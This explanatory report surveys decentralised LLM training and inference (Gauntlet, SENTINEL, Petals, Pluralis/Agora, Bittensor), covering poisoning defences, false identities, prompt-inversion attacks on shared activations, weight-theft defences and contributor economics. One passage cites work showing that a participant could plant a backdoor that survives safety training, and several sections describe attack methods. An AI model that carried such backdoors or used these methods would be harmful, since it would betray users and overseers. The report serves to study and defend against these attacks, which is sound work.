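A copier sometimes gets +1 by chance, but its marks average near zero, while an honest contributor's average stays positive. The validator multiplies this average by a rating of the contributor's performance, so copying earns almost nothing. It also runs checks that take little compute on more contributors, testing whether they submitted on time, in the right format and from an up-to-date copy of the model. Each failure cuts the average by a quarter. The shared update uses the submissions of the highest-scoring contributors, and the scores also determine payments.

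Gauntlet's weaknesses come mostly from noisy scores and limited checking. Scores vary so much from one round to the next that Lidin and colleagues rank contributors against each other with a rating system designed for multiplayer games. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, validators could test only five contributors per round, although each update included work from 15, so a contributor could go several rounds without a full test. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some bad behaviour may go undetected and that a contributor can submit one harmful update before its score falls.

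A score based on measured improvement can also reward luck. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026), who propose in *DeRelayL* that participants train a model in turn, point out that someone who only adds random noise may occasionally get the best result.

The evidence that Gauntlet works in ordinary conditions is reasonably good. The 1.2-billion-parameter model scored close to a conventionally trained one on three benchmarks, with 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 against 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9. In simulations, a contributor that processed twice as much data received a clearly higher rating, and one that fell three rounds behind soon lost its standing. These simulations tested diligence and lateness, so they provide little evidence of how the system would handle a skilled attacker.

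### Poisoning in a split model

Loss scores are hard to apply when each worker holds only one stage. A single stage cannot predict a token, so the checker would need the rest of the model to measure the loss. SENTINEL instead checks the numbers that pass between stages. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and work like this:

1. During the first 1,000 training steps, when all workers are honest, each verifier records a running average of the activations and gradients.
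2. After that, it compares each worker's output with the average in four ways and flags unusually large deviations. The thresholds adjust as training proceeds.
3. If a worker sends suspicious activations, the verifier warns the later stages so that they do not blame the next worker. In the backward pass, it sends back the stored average gradient, so the worker does not learn that it has been caught.
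4. Five minor violations lead to a ban, and so does a single extreme one. A worker that behaves well for 100 steps has one violation removed.

SENTINEL's verifiers need no GPU and do not repeat the workers' computations, whereas full duplication would use half the swarm's computing power. In a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, three of every eight workers were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL caught 92 per cent of them, and the final loss was 3.831, compared with 3.821 without an attack. About one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, it caught 69 per cent of the malicious workers, and the loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack.

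Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL misses mostly do little harm, and their tests broadly support this. However, some subtle corruption of the gradients went completely undetected and raised the loss by as much as 0.17, which means a perplexity nearly 19 per cent higher. False alarms also matter, because a volunteer who is wrongly banned may not come back. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of every eight flagged workers were honest.

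SENTINEL also cannot be the only defence. It does not check the averaging between replicas, and it assumes that all machines in the first and last stages, and most machines in every other stage, are honest. Checks on loss and average activations may miss an attack that leaves ordinary performance intact. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) found that a participant controlling a single middle stage could plant hidden behaviour in a small model during fine-tuning, and that later safety training often failed to remove it.

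### False identities

Many of these defences count participants, and one person can register as several. An attacker who controls most of the workers in a stage can make the honest minority look like the outliers. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many malicious workers a swarm can contain if it assigns workers to stages at random:

*b* ≤ *d* × *p* / 2 − *p* × √(*d*/2 × ln(*p*/ε))

Here *b* is the number of malicious workers, *p* the number of stages, *d* the number of workers per stage and ε the accepted risk that some stage loses its honest majority. With five stages of 16 workers, like the middle of Pluralis-8B, and a risk of 5 per cent, the formula allows nine malicious workers out of 80. This limit is cautious, and the swarm could probably tolerate more. But the limit doesn't hold if workers choose their own stages, as Petals servers choose their own blocks, because an attacker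 could then put every machine in one stage.

Agora limits false identities by controlling who can join. Its admission service, the Authorizer, can check that a machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection, that other machines can reach it, and that it runs an unmodified copy of the software. It can also require the owner to log in, so that Pluralis can later exclude the machine or the whole account. The Authorizer then chooses which stage the machine joins. In Pluralis-8B, an attacker would have needed eight of the 12 contributor places in a middle stage to control half of that stage's workers.

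Admission alone would not stop an intruder from contacting honest machines directly, so Agora gives each admitted machine a credential:

1. The machine has a pair of linked cryptographic keys, one public and one private. The Authorizer signs a short document that contains the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry time.
2. When two machines connect, they exchange credentials and check the Authorizer's signature. They already have the Authorizer's public key, so they do not need to contact it.
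3. Each machine signs part of the conversation with its private key. This proves that the credential belongs to it and that it has not simply copied someone else's.
4. The credential soon expires. To remove a machine, Pluralis refuses to renew it.

A machine also cannot invent training results for the run's public record. Pluralis accepts progress reports only from trainers with a valid signature, and it records the identity of any machine that forges a report.

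The software check is the weakest part of this arrangement. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis cannot confirm that a contributor's machine is doing the work it joined to do. An owner with full control of a PC may be able to pass the check when joining and change the software later. Agora also uses plain averages, weighted by the number of texts each worker reports processing, so a dishonest worker could overstate its influence. Agora's listed components do not include SENTINEL, although Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL's verifiers to be a simple addition to trainers.

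It is also unclear how hard it would be for one person to obtain several identities. Pluralis-8B received join requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. Its 330 machines came from 176 operators, so some operators legitimately ran more than one. Avraham and colleagues describe no test of whether two accounts belong to the same person. If the memory check works, however, each extra identity requires another suitable GPU, which makes a large attack expensive.

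### The return of a central authority

Pluralis alone decides who may take part in a system meant to train models without a central operator. It can change the entry rules during a run and exclude any account or machine. A court or government could order it to do so.

Avraham and colleagues reply that unknown machines may be too slow, unreliable or malicious to be allowed to join without conditions. Screening them before they join keeps the disruption out of the network. They also separate admission from training. The Authorizer handles no activations or parameters, and machines check each other's credentials locally, so the Authorizer does not slow the run or monitor every exchange.

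This answers the objection about speed much better than the one about power. Someone still decides who can join, even if the daily work goes on without them. But the alternatives also rely on someone trusted. The Petals scheme needs a third party to confirm mismatches, and SENTINEL needs trusted verifiers. Gauntlet lets anyone register, but in the 2025 version the validator with the largest financial stake chose whose contributions went into each update and supplied the official copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could spread these tasks among several validators. Until a large run does so successfully, projects must in practice trust someone either to decide who joins or to judge the work.

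## What participants can see: prompts and model weights

A server can copy everything it receives and still return correct results, so checks for faulty or dishonest work would not detect the copying. In a chat, the copy contains the user's prompt in encoded form. In a training run, each worker also holds part of the model, which the model's owner may want to keep private.

### From activations back to words

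The owner of the first server in a Petals chain can read the prompt with very little computation. The client sends that server one row of the embedding table for each token, and the table is public because anyone can download BLOOM. The owner can identify each token by comparing its row with the 250,880 rows in the table. Rounding to 8 bits does not hide the token, because the rounded row is still far closer to its original than to any other row. The owner can also read the reply, because the client sends each new token through the same chain. The owner of the last server can multiply the final activations by the same table to find which token the model gives the highest probability.

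Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2022 that Petals servers holding the model's first layers could recover the user's tokens. Fine-tuning exposes the user's training texts in the same way.

Further down the chain, the activations no longer match any row of the table, but an attacker with a copy of the earlier blocks can still recover the prompt one token at a time. Each block mixes in information from earlier tokens only, so the activations at the first position depend on the first token alone. The attacker can run every token in the vocabulary through the blocks, keep the one that reproduces the recorded activations, and move on to the second position. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes 3.2 million trials, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once would take 32,000^100.

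Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, prove that this search recovers the prompt perfectly, and then shorten it:

1. The attacker starts with invented embeddings, runs them through the earlier blocks and adjusts them over 2,000 rounds until the result is close to the recorded activations.
2. For each position, the attacker lists the ten tokens nearest to the adjusted embedding and ten that a small language model considers likely to come next.
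3. The attacker runs these candidates through the blocks and keeps the one that fits best.

They simulated a 65-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 blocks, split evenly among three to five machines. The user's machine always held the first part, and they used one later machine to try to read the prompt. The table gives the results for 150 airline reviews and five machines.

| Attacker's place in the chain | Blocks before it | Tokens recovered | Names and key terms recovered in full |
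|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 16 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| Third | 32 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| Fourth | 48 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Fifth | 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

With four machines and 60 blocks to undo, the method recovered 88.4 per cent of tokens, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best earlier method. Accuracy on medical and legal texts was above 90 per cent. It was still about 85 per cent when the user had fine-tuned the model and the attacker did not know the changes to the earlier blocks.

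Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, also counted how often an attack recovered a prompt exactly. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and prompts of up to 63 tokens, it did so for 53 per cent of prompts after two of the 32 blocks, 32 per cent after 16 and 4 per cent after the last. They recovered their longest prompt, a medical one of 4,112 tokens, from the middle of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a token-matching score of 87 out of 100. They recovered none of the long prompts word for word, but an imperfect copy can still reveal someone's symptoms.

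Scores seem to fall at greater depth more because the attacks are limited than because information is lost. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) cites a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two prompts produce the same activations. Its method worked backwards from the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 and recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token on one workstation GPU. An existing program, SIPIT, recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. An attacker can detect a wrong recovery because the recovered text does not reproduce the recorded activations. The prompts were short and the model was tiny, so these results give little indication of how long recovery would take on a large model.

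Time is the main limit on an attacker in a swarm like Petals. Recovering a prompt from activations 60 blocks deep means running those blocks thousands of times, and few volunteers have the memory for that. An attacker could use the swarm itself, since Petals servers run forward and backward passes for any client. At the speed of Petals' test across Europe and North America, 2,000 forward passes over a 128-token prompt would take about two hours. The attacker can store the activations and recover the prompt later.

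### Attackers who know only their own blocks

Attacks that run the earlier blocks need those blocks' weights, which Petals makes public. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, show that an attacker can infer prompts without them. They found that the activations at each position depend much more on the token there than on earlier tokens. When they changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the activations changed far more at that word than at the words after it.

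Their attacker runs both a client and a server. The client sends known texts through the swarm, the server records the activations, and the attacker trains a small classifier to predict each activation's token. With unlimited queries, this recovered more than 90 per cent of the text, even when the practice texts came from a different source than the victim's. With few queries and no practice texts, it usually recovered more than half. Activations from early layers leaked more than those from later ones. The models tested included GPT-2 and recent small models such as Llama 3.2, so the results may differ for large models.

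Withholding a model's weights would therefore not keep its users' prompts private. All these experiments took place in the laboratory. Qu and colleagues told the developers of Petals and of a similar project, LocalAI, about their attack 60 days before publishing it.

### Choosing who runs the blocks

Borzunov and colleagues advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up their own swarm. Using only trusted servers doesn't reduce quality and works with any graphics card. But the user has to trust every server in the chain, since the last server in the simulations recovered almost as much as the second. A client that rules out most of a public swarm will often find only a slow chain or none.

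A private swarm avoids strangers, but its members must own enough GPUs to run the model. A few friends with 16 GB cards could run the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, while BLOOM would need something like the GPUs of a university laboratory. Private swarms don't help people without such friends, whom public swarms were meant to help.

Keeping the first blocks on the user's own machine protects the prompt only partly. An attacker has to do more than look up rows in a table, and generation need not slow down, because blocks on the user's own GPU add no round trips. A quarter of Llama 2's blocks take up about 9 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a 12 GB gaming card. But in Qu and colleagues' tests the user held between a fifth and a third of the model, and the next machine still recovered about 92 per cent of the tokens. An 8 GB card can hold only two or three of BLOOM's blocks, which would protect the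 prompt even less.

### Noise, encryption and confidential hardware

Adding random noise to the activations before sending them can be done on any card and takes almost no time, but it lowers the quality of the output. In Qu and colleagues' tests, mild noise left 87.7 per cent of tokens recoverable. Noise ten times as strong left 79.5 per cent recoverable and severely damaged the generated text. Rounding the activations to 8 bits, as Petals does anyway, made little difference. Rounding to 4 bits reduced recovery considerably but raised the perplexity of the output to 28.3, a severe loss of quality. Dong and colleagues tried noise, rounding and randomly dropped values against an attacker without the weights, and none stopped the attack without ruining the model's usefulness.

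Another kind of noise replaces some of the prompt's words with similar ones before the model sees them. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) replaces each eligible word with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), where a smaller ε means more privacy. At its default of ε = 4, it changes about 1.8 per cent of them, leaving nearly all of the prompt readable. At ε = 1 it would change 27 per cent, which would often change the meaning of the question.

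Secure multi-party computation lets several machines compute a result together without revealing the data to any of them. To hide the number 7, a client could send 102 to one server and −95 to another. Each server multiplies its share by 3, and the client adds the results, 306 and −285, to get 21. Neither server can recover the 7 unless the two combine their shares. Additions and multiplications by public weights work this way, but other steps in a transformer block require the servers to exchange messages. Even one extra round trip of 100 milliseconds per block would add seven seconds per token for BLOOM's 70 blocks, and real protocols need more than one.

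*LLM-Redactor* applied the method only to the embedding lookup, so the later layers still work on ordinary activations, which the attacks described above can invert. *PermLLM* (2024) protects the whole computation and promises results "within 3 Seconds" over long-distance links, but it relies on a third party for preparation and assumes that everyone follows the protocol. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) saves time by having the user run a model's public layers at home, so that only the provider's secret layers need protection. That does not help a Petals user, because every layer is public and the user cannot run them all at home. Multi-party computation needs no special chips, so home cards could take part, but one volunteer with two machines could hold both shares of a secret.

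Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on data it cannot decrypt. According to *LLM-Redactor*, this is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation. A 10,000-fold slowdown would reduce Petals' speed from 0.83 tokens a second to about one token every three hours.

Confidential-computing GPUs are the most practical of the technical defences. They certify their software and keep data encrypted outside the chip, so the owner cannot simply read the activations. The chip computes on ordinary numbers, so quality does not suffer. The extra time goes mainly into encrypting the data that enters and leaves the chip, which for a chat is only a few kilobytes per token. But NVIDIA sells the feature on data-centre cards such as the H100, not on its GeForce gaming cards. Some small secure enclaves can hold only the first one or two layers, and protecting only those leaves the weakness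 that Dong and colleagues exploited after the second block.

### Compared with a commercial service

A commercial chat service sees more than any Petals server, and without any effort. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out that users send their prompts word for word to the provider's central servers, which may log them. The provider can read every customer's conversations, so one break-in or court order can expose many people. A Petals server sees only the sessions that clients route through it.

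The provider is easier to hold accountable. Its customers know who it is and have a contract with it, and in many countries privacy law limits what it may do with their data. They can read the terms, complain to a regulator or sue. A Petals user has no contract with the volunteers, may not know who or where they are, and would probably never learn that one of them had kept a copy of the prompt. For a medical or legal question, a reputable provider with strict terms is therefore safer than a public swarm, and a private swarm is safer than either if its members trust each other.

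### Who holds the weights

Petals serves public models, and every contributor to a data-parallel run holds the whole model, so organisers can withhold the complete weights only when training splits the model across participants. Withholding them would let a project charge for access to the model and share the income with those who trained it.

Splitting a model between contributors does not, on its own, keep it secret for long. A contributor can repeatedly leave and rejoin under a new name until they have collected the weights from every stage. Splitting also does not keep the model from the organiser. Pluralis had its own machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B, so the company held all the weights, even if no single machine put them together. This conflicts with the statement by Avraham and colleagues that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" in Agora.

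### Pieces that stop fitting together

*Unextractable Protocol Models*, also from Pluralis, proposes a defence against contributors who collect stages over time. At regular intervals, two neighbouring stages change their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if each stage had a single weight, 6 for stage 1 and 5 for stage 2, together they would multiply the input by 30. At each change, stage 1 multiplies its weight by a random factor, stage 2 divides its weight by the same factor, and both then delete the factor.

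| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| After change 1 (factor 2) | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| After change 2 (factor 5) | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| After change 3 (factor 4) | 240 | 0.125 | 30 |
| Stage 1 after change 1, stage 2 after change 3 | 12 | 0.125 | 1.5 |

An attacker with the two mismatched pieces needs the factors from changes 2 and 3 to repair them, but the machine that joined for change 3 knows only the factor from that change. That factor would be enough if the pieces were only one change apart, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they take part.

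In a real model, the factor is a large random matrix, with about 4.2 million entries if the activations have 2,048 numbers per token. The paper mostly uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them, so rounding errors grow slowly. The method changes all of a transformer block's weights in a way that depends on the stages on both sides, so an attacker needs copies of every stage from nearly the same moment.

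The defence does not hide prompts from the servers, because a server receives each new matrix and can use it to convert the activations back to their earlier form. A classifier trained before the change would therefore still work.

### How well the defence held up

The first experiments tested whether the changes damage the model. After 10,000 changes, the perplexity of two small models, with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters, had risen by less than 0.01. At lower precision, errors eventually made the models unusable unless each machine kept a high-precision copy on disk and refreshed its working copy from it. With a change every 30 seconds, text generation took about 3 per cent longer and used 10 per cent more GPU memory. Training three sizes of GPT-2 with orthogonal matrices gave almost the same final loss as ordinary training (3.17 against 3.16 for the largest).

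In this form, the method can't be used to train with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of squared gradients, and squaring discards the signs needed to convert these averages after a change. The experiments therefore used another optimizer, Muon. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, so it could not have used this version.

The researchers then attacked the method by joining mismatched pieces of a billion-parameter Llama model. The result had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as an untrained model. Training it further to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch, and reaching 17 took at least 80 per cent. A thief would therefore save at most 40 per cent of the computing.

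An attacker can also solve for the missing matrix directly by comparing activations, if the same text passes through both stages at the two different times. *Unextractable Protocol Models* considers this impractical because texts reach machines at random and rarely repeat. That is convincing for training, but in a public chat service, an attacker could send the same long prompts repeatedly until they happened to reach one of the attacker's machines at both times.

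### What it assumes about collusion

The method protects against people who collect stages one after another, but not against a group with a machine in every stage at once, because its members can pool their weights. The paper therefore assumes that most participants are honest, that any group of attackers controls a small share of the machines, and that the system assigns stages at random.

The number of stages also matters a great deal. The paper gives the chance of a complete theft, if the system reassigned every place at random at each change, as

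- without the defence: [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*RT*)]^*S*
- with it: about (*T* − 2) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(3*R*)]^*S*, as long as the result is small

Here *p* is the attackers' share of the machines, *R* the number of replicas per stage, *S* the number of stages and *T* the number of changes. With 16 replicas and seven stages, as in a run shaped like Pluralis-8B, attackers with a 1 per cent share would have a 99 per cent chance of collecting an undefended model within 40 changes. The defence cuts this to about 4 or 5 per cent, but the chance rises to roughly 70 per cent over 1,000 changes. With 30 stages, the defence keeps the chance negligible even after a million changes. In practice, machines would keep their stages for a long time, as the paper recommends, which would give attackers far fewer attempts. The method was tested only in simulations on a single machine, without a real swarm or real attackers.

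### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone without access to the weights can still imitate a model by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training their own model to give similar ones. *Unextractable Protocol Models* cites such attacks on targets ranging from simple prediction services in 2016 to language models and translation systems in 2020. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered a commercial language model's final layer, which turns activations into token scores, using a limited number of queries.

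The changing matrices do nothing to prevent this, because they leave the model's answers the same. Companies with closed models have the same problem, and can limit queries or close suspicious accounts. A swarm that sold access to its model would need someone to do the same. If, like Petals, it gave clients the final activations instead of finished text, it would also give imitators much more information with every answer.

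## Who contributes, and who pays

People can use Petals indefinitely without running a server. Borzunov and colleagues recognised in 2022 that this could leave a swarm with too few servers for its users. Someone who runs a server pays for its electricity but gets replies no faster than a free rider, a user who contributes nothing, because the swarm treats all clients alike.

Training runs have free riders too, but only after training ends. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, including people who contributed nothing to the run. Projects have responded by appealing to goodwill, offering priority in the queue or cryptocurrency, and promising a share in the model.

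### Goodwill and kudos

Volunteers can supply a great deal of computing when they care about the purpose. Folding@home grew fastest during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most of the volunteers who trained sahajBERT spoke Bengali, the model's language. Volunteering for a chat swarm is less inspiring, because it means keeping a computer online indefinitely to answer strangers' questions.

Free riding matters less in a small group whose members all bring a computer. In *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, Belshaw and Watson (2026) describe a plan to run one model across the computers of people in an online session. They first planned to use co/core, a co-operative whose members do AI work for one another and keep a public record of it. They switched to software called SwarmLLM because they wanted something smaller that a group could experience together, not because the exchange of work had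 failed.

For larger swarms, Borzunov and colleagues proposed a system of points. Servers would earn them, and their owners could spend them on faster inference and fine-tuning or exchange them for other rewards. AI Horde, a network of volunteers' GPUs that generates images and text, runs a similar system. AI Horde's *Kudos* explains how it works:

1. A user sends a request to a central server, which sets its price in points called kudos. The user's kudos balance decides the request's place in the queue. Anonymous users have a balance of 0, and registered users have at least 25.
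2. If the request exceeds certain limits, it goes ahead only if the user can pay for it.
3. One volunteer's machine runs the whole model and completes the request. Its owner earns the full price even if the user had no kudos.
4. Owners also earn a small amount for every ten minutes that their machines are available.

The rules forbid buying and selling kudos, but people can give them away. Donors to the project receive some kudos as thanks, and the developers offset these with kudos their own machines have earned.

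According to AI Horde, anonymous users send most of the requests the network completes, and machine owners leave most of their kudos unspent. Free riders therefore get most of the output, and the system survives because contributors take out less than they put in. Unspent kudos are only partly the donation that AI Horde describes, since a large balance also keeps its owner near the front of the queue. In dbzer0's *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?*, the project's developer defends unrestricted access and invites anyone who disagrees to host a version with different rules.

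AI Horde also lists practical reasons for lending a GPU. A person with a weak card can earn kudos on small models and spend them on a large model their card could not run. A developer can earn kudos overnight and spend them on 50 images at once, each from a different machine. These reasons would also apply to Petals, but the accounting would be harder. AI Horde's central server handles each request and credits one machine for it. A Petals reply passes through several servers, and no central server counts their work, so the swarm would need a ledger that all the servers' operators trust.

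### Tokens for training a model

Contributors to Covenant-72B earned cryptocurrency. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that continually issues new tokens and shares them among 128 projects called subnets. Each subnet also has its own token. According to Bittensor's documentation from January 2025, 41 per cent of a subnet's rewards went to the people who did the computing, 41 per cent to validators and their financial backers, and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner.

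The contributors had large costs to recover. Lidin and colleagues give enough detail for a rough estimate:

- Each contributor processed 192 texts of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps, or about 11.8 million tokens a round.
- The run's 1.1 trillion tokens therefore required about 93,000 accepted submissions.
- Contributors made about 24.4 submissions for every 16.9 that the validator accepted, which brings the total to about 135,000.
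- Each submission occupied eight GPUs for about 21 minutes, so the whole run took about 380,000 GPU-hours.

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) lists a lowest price of $1.47 an hour and a median of $4.18 for an H100 on the rental market vast.ai at the end of May 2026. At those prices, 380,000 hours would cost between $0.6 million and $1.6 million. The contributors used B200s, which are newer and faster, so the real cost was probably higher.

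Selling the model could not easily cover that cost, because Covenant AI, the lab behind the run, released it under a free licence. The money had to come from people who bought the tokens. Gaspar, in *State of Bittensor*, puts the whole network's revenue at just over $17 million a year in spring 2026. He also mentions earlier concern that subnets produced little in return for tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if the value of new tokens has since halved, customers pay for only a small part of the work, and investors hoping the tokens will gain value pay for the rest. Gaspar owns a company that provides data on Bittensor and discloses that he benefits from interest in the network, so he has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

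Investors also decide how much each subnet can pay. From November 2025, a subnet's share of new tokens depended on how much money investors were moving into it. Since June 2026, Bittensor has based the share on a moving average of the subnet token's price. A training run can therefore lose part of its budget if traders lose interest, even when the training is going well.

Covenant-72B attracted enough contributors to replace those who left, which is the best evidence that tokens can pay for useful training. But margins were thin. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that the token's price and the cost of B200s left contributors little room to optimise, and that performance no longer improved as it had in smaller runs. Between runs, the subnet destroyed almost all the rewards meant for contributors to avoid paying for idle machines. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning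 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that the leader of a contest held in the meantime was earning about $5,000 a day. Across the network, Gaspar counted 67 of the 128 subnets destroying at least 99 per cent of such rewards in April 2026, and asks whether Bittensor was overpaying contributors in the first place.

People who keep their tokens also depend on what the project's owners do. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralization theatre" and of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them and had only sold some of his own tokens, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's main token fell 15 per cent on the day Covenant AI announced its exit. Gaspar reports that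 Covenant AI also sold its holdings in its own subnets, whose tokens lost up to 40 per cent almost at once. A contributor who had saved rewards from the run would have lost the same share of their value.

### Tokens for useless work

Pearl, another blockchain network, pays for GPU work without measuring whether it is useful. Its promoters said the same work would both secure the blockchain and run AI models. The work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is also most of what a language model does. Pearl checks that each multiplication is correct but not that the numbers come from a model, and the people who do the work choose the numbers.

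Pearl's largest measured pool of contributors accepted 44 results from a program Basu wrote to multiply random numbers. He also searched the most popular Pearl software for signs of AI code and found none. The search alone proves little, because programmers can hide such signs. But the software also used under 4 GB of GPU memory, too little for the large models that would match the size of Pearl's tables. Basu estimates that the network had the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs drawing 112 megawatts, and that they produced no useful AI results.

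The reason was that running a real model alongside the paid work would have slowed that work by an estimated 10 to 30 per cent and turned a small profit into a loss. Basu calculates that the network paid out tokens worth about $1.63 million a day, while renting its GPUs would have cost about $1.54 million, a margin of 6 per cent. The token's price also rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell back to $0.61 within ten days in May 2026, so many people were probably betting on the price. The profit estimates are uncertain. When Basu ran the standard software on rented RTX 3090s for about eight hours, he received tokens worth about $0.95 for $5.70 in rent, much less than his model predicts.

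Other people paid for this too. Rents for cheap GPUs on vast.ai rose by about 38 per cent after the software came out, compared with about 15 per cent for data-centre GPUs. Basu attributes the difference to Pearl, though other causes may have contributed. The validators in Covenant-72B avoided Pearl's problem by paying for measured improvements to the model.

### A share in the model

Pluralis proposes to pay contributors from the model's income. If nobody can copy the complete weights, users have to pay the swarm for access, and the contributors can divide the proceeds. Avraham and colleagues argue that this would make open participation economically sustainable. Free riders could not download the trained model, whereas anyone can download Covenant-72B.

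Pluralis-8B did not test this idea, because Pluralis held all the weights. The public dashboard showed contributors a score and their rank, which could be a basis for dividing income, but there was no income to divide. A share in this model would probably not be worth much either, since people can already download finished models of the same size for free. A share would be worth more in a model that users could not get elsewhere, but training one would cost far more.

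### Who came to Pluralis-8B

Even so, 612 clients applied to join, and Pluralis admitted 208. The applicants sent more than 3.3 million requests, an average of over 5,000 each, mostly because their software kept retrying while all 60 places were taken.

The 208 admitted clients waited a median of 5.8 hours. About one in five got in on the first request, while the slowest tenth waited at least two days, and one waited 11 days. Of the 208, 106 later returned and were admitted again. Clients that were never admitted stopped trying after a median of eight minutes.

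Avraham and colleagues required contributors to have a 200 Mbit/s connection with a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. They had estimated that a contributor might have to send and receive 113 to 186 Mbit/s in the worst case. In their tests with simulated contributors, averaging failed more often at 50 or 100 Mbit/s.

Pluralis also restricted the types of GPU, because it wanted to show that training did not depend on the most powerful data-centre chips. RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards made up 55 per cent of the 330 contributors' machines. The L40S, a data-centre card, made up 22 per cent, and two types of expensive workstation card made up the rest. Between late May and late June, the RTX 4090 fell from about 32 per cent of the active machines to 9 per cent, while the L40S rose from 29 to 35 per cent and became the most common card.

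The machines had a median of 504 GB of main memory, so at least half were probably servers or large workstations, and home PCs were probably a minority. A gaming PC usually has 16 to 64 GB, and most desktop motherboards can hold no more than 256 GB. This is an inference from the hardware, since Avraham and colleagues do not count home machines. The connection speeds also suggest it, with a median download speed of 703 Mbit/s and a maximum of 7.7 Gbit/s. A gaming card does not show that a machine is in a home, since rented servers can have them too.

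Contributing costs much more on a rented machine than on one the contributor already owns. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. Running one at full power for three days, roughly the average stay, uses about 41 kWh, or $8 of electricity at $0.20 per kWh. Renting one for three days would have cost $22 at the lowest May 2026 price and $86 at the median.

The participation figures cover hardware, waiting times and departures, but not why people contributed. Some may have wanted to support open models or see their machine on the dashboard, and others may have hoped for a later reward. The long queue shows that Pluralis could fill 60 places for five weeks, but not how many people would keep paying for thousands of machines over many months.

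### Electricity per million tokens

The Petals test across Europe and North America allows an estimate of the cost of running a model. Borzunov and colleagues list the 14 GPUs that ran BLOOM, and the table adds the manufacturer's maximum power rating for each card.

| GPU | Number | Watts each | Watts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 2 | 170 | 340 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| RTX 3090 | 2 | 350 | 700 |
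| RTX A4000 | 2 | 140 | 280 |
| RTX A5000 | 4 | 230 | 920 |
| All | 14 | | 3,240 |

Assume that electricity costs $0.20 per kWh, which is close to what US households pay, and ignore the rest of each computer. A million tokens then cost:

- **One user generating text, at 0.83 tokens a second:** 335 hours × 3.24 kW = 1,084 kWh, or about $217
- **Batches of 64 texts in forward passes, at 179.4 tokens a second:** 1.55 hours × 3.24 kW = 5 kWh, or about $1

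The second figure is for reading text, as in classification, not writing it. The first is too high because it assumes that all 14 cards constantly draw full power. With one user, only one server computes at any moment, while the others wait for their turn or for a message. If a waiting card draws about 30 watts, the swarm uses about 620 watts and the cost falls to about $42. More users would also reduce idle time. In the 2022 test, eight clients sharing 12 servers got 6.4 times as many tokens in total as one client alone. The same gain would cut the $217 to about $34.

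Generating one text at a time is expensive in a data centre too. On eight A100s, BLOOM generated 3.95 tokens a second for a single text and 95.8 for 32 texts at once. At the median rent of $1.14 an hour for each A100 in May 2026, a million tokens would cost about $640 for a single text and $26 for 32 at once. The rent covers the hardware, the electricity and the owner's profit. In 2025, several companies that serve many customers charged less than $1 per million tokens for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model far newer than BLOOM. A swarm like the one in the test could not match that price for chat, even if its contributors charged only for electricity.

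The data-centre GPUs also use less energy. Eight A100s draw up to 3.2 kW, almost the same as the 14 cards in the swarm, but they generated a single text nearly five times as fast. Data-centre cooling takes extra power, but not nearly enough to close that gap. A home GPU's heat is useful in winter but may add to air-conditioning costs in summer.

### Wear and data limits

Lending a GPU has a hardware cost as well as an electricity cost. A $1,000 card that lasts for five years of continuous use costs about 2.3 cents an hour. Fourteen such cards cost $0.32 an hour, about half as much as the swarm's electricity at full power. But an owner may have bought the card for games anyway, in which case the only extra hardware cost is the wear the swarm causes, which is hard to measure.

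Monthly data limits are a bigger obstacle to training than to text generation. A Petals server that serves one user around the clock at the tested speed receives about 1 GB a day. A middle-stage worker in Pluralis-8B downloaded roughly 55 Mbit/s, or almost 600 GB a day. At that rate, a household with a monthly limit of 1 TB would reach it in less than two days. Training the much smaller sahajBERT at the average volunteer's rate would have reached the same limit in six days.

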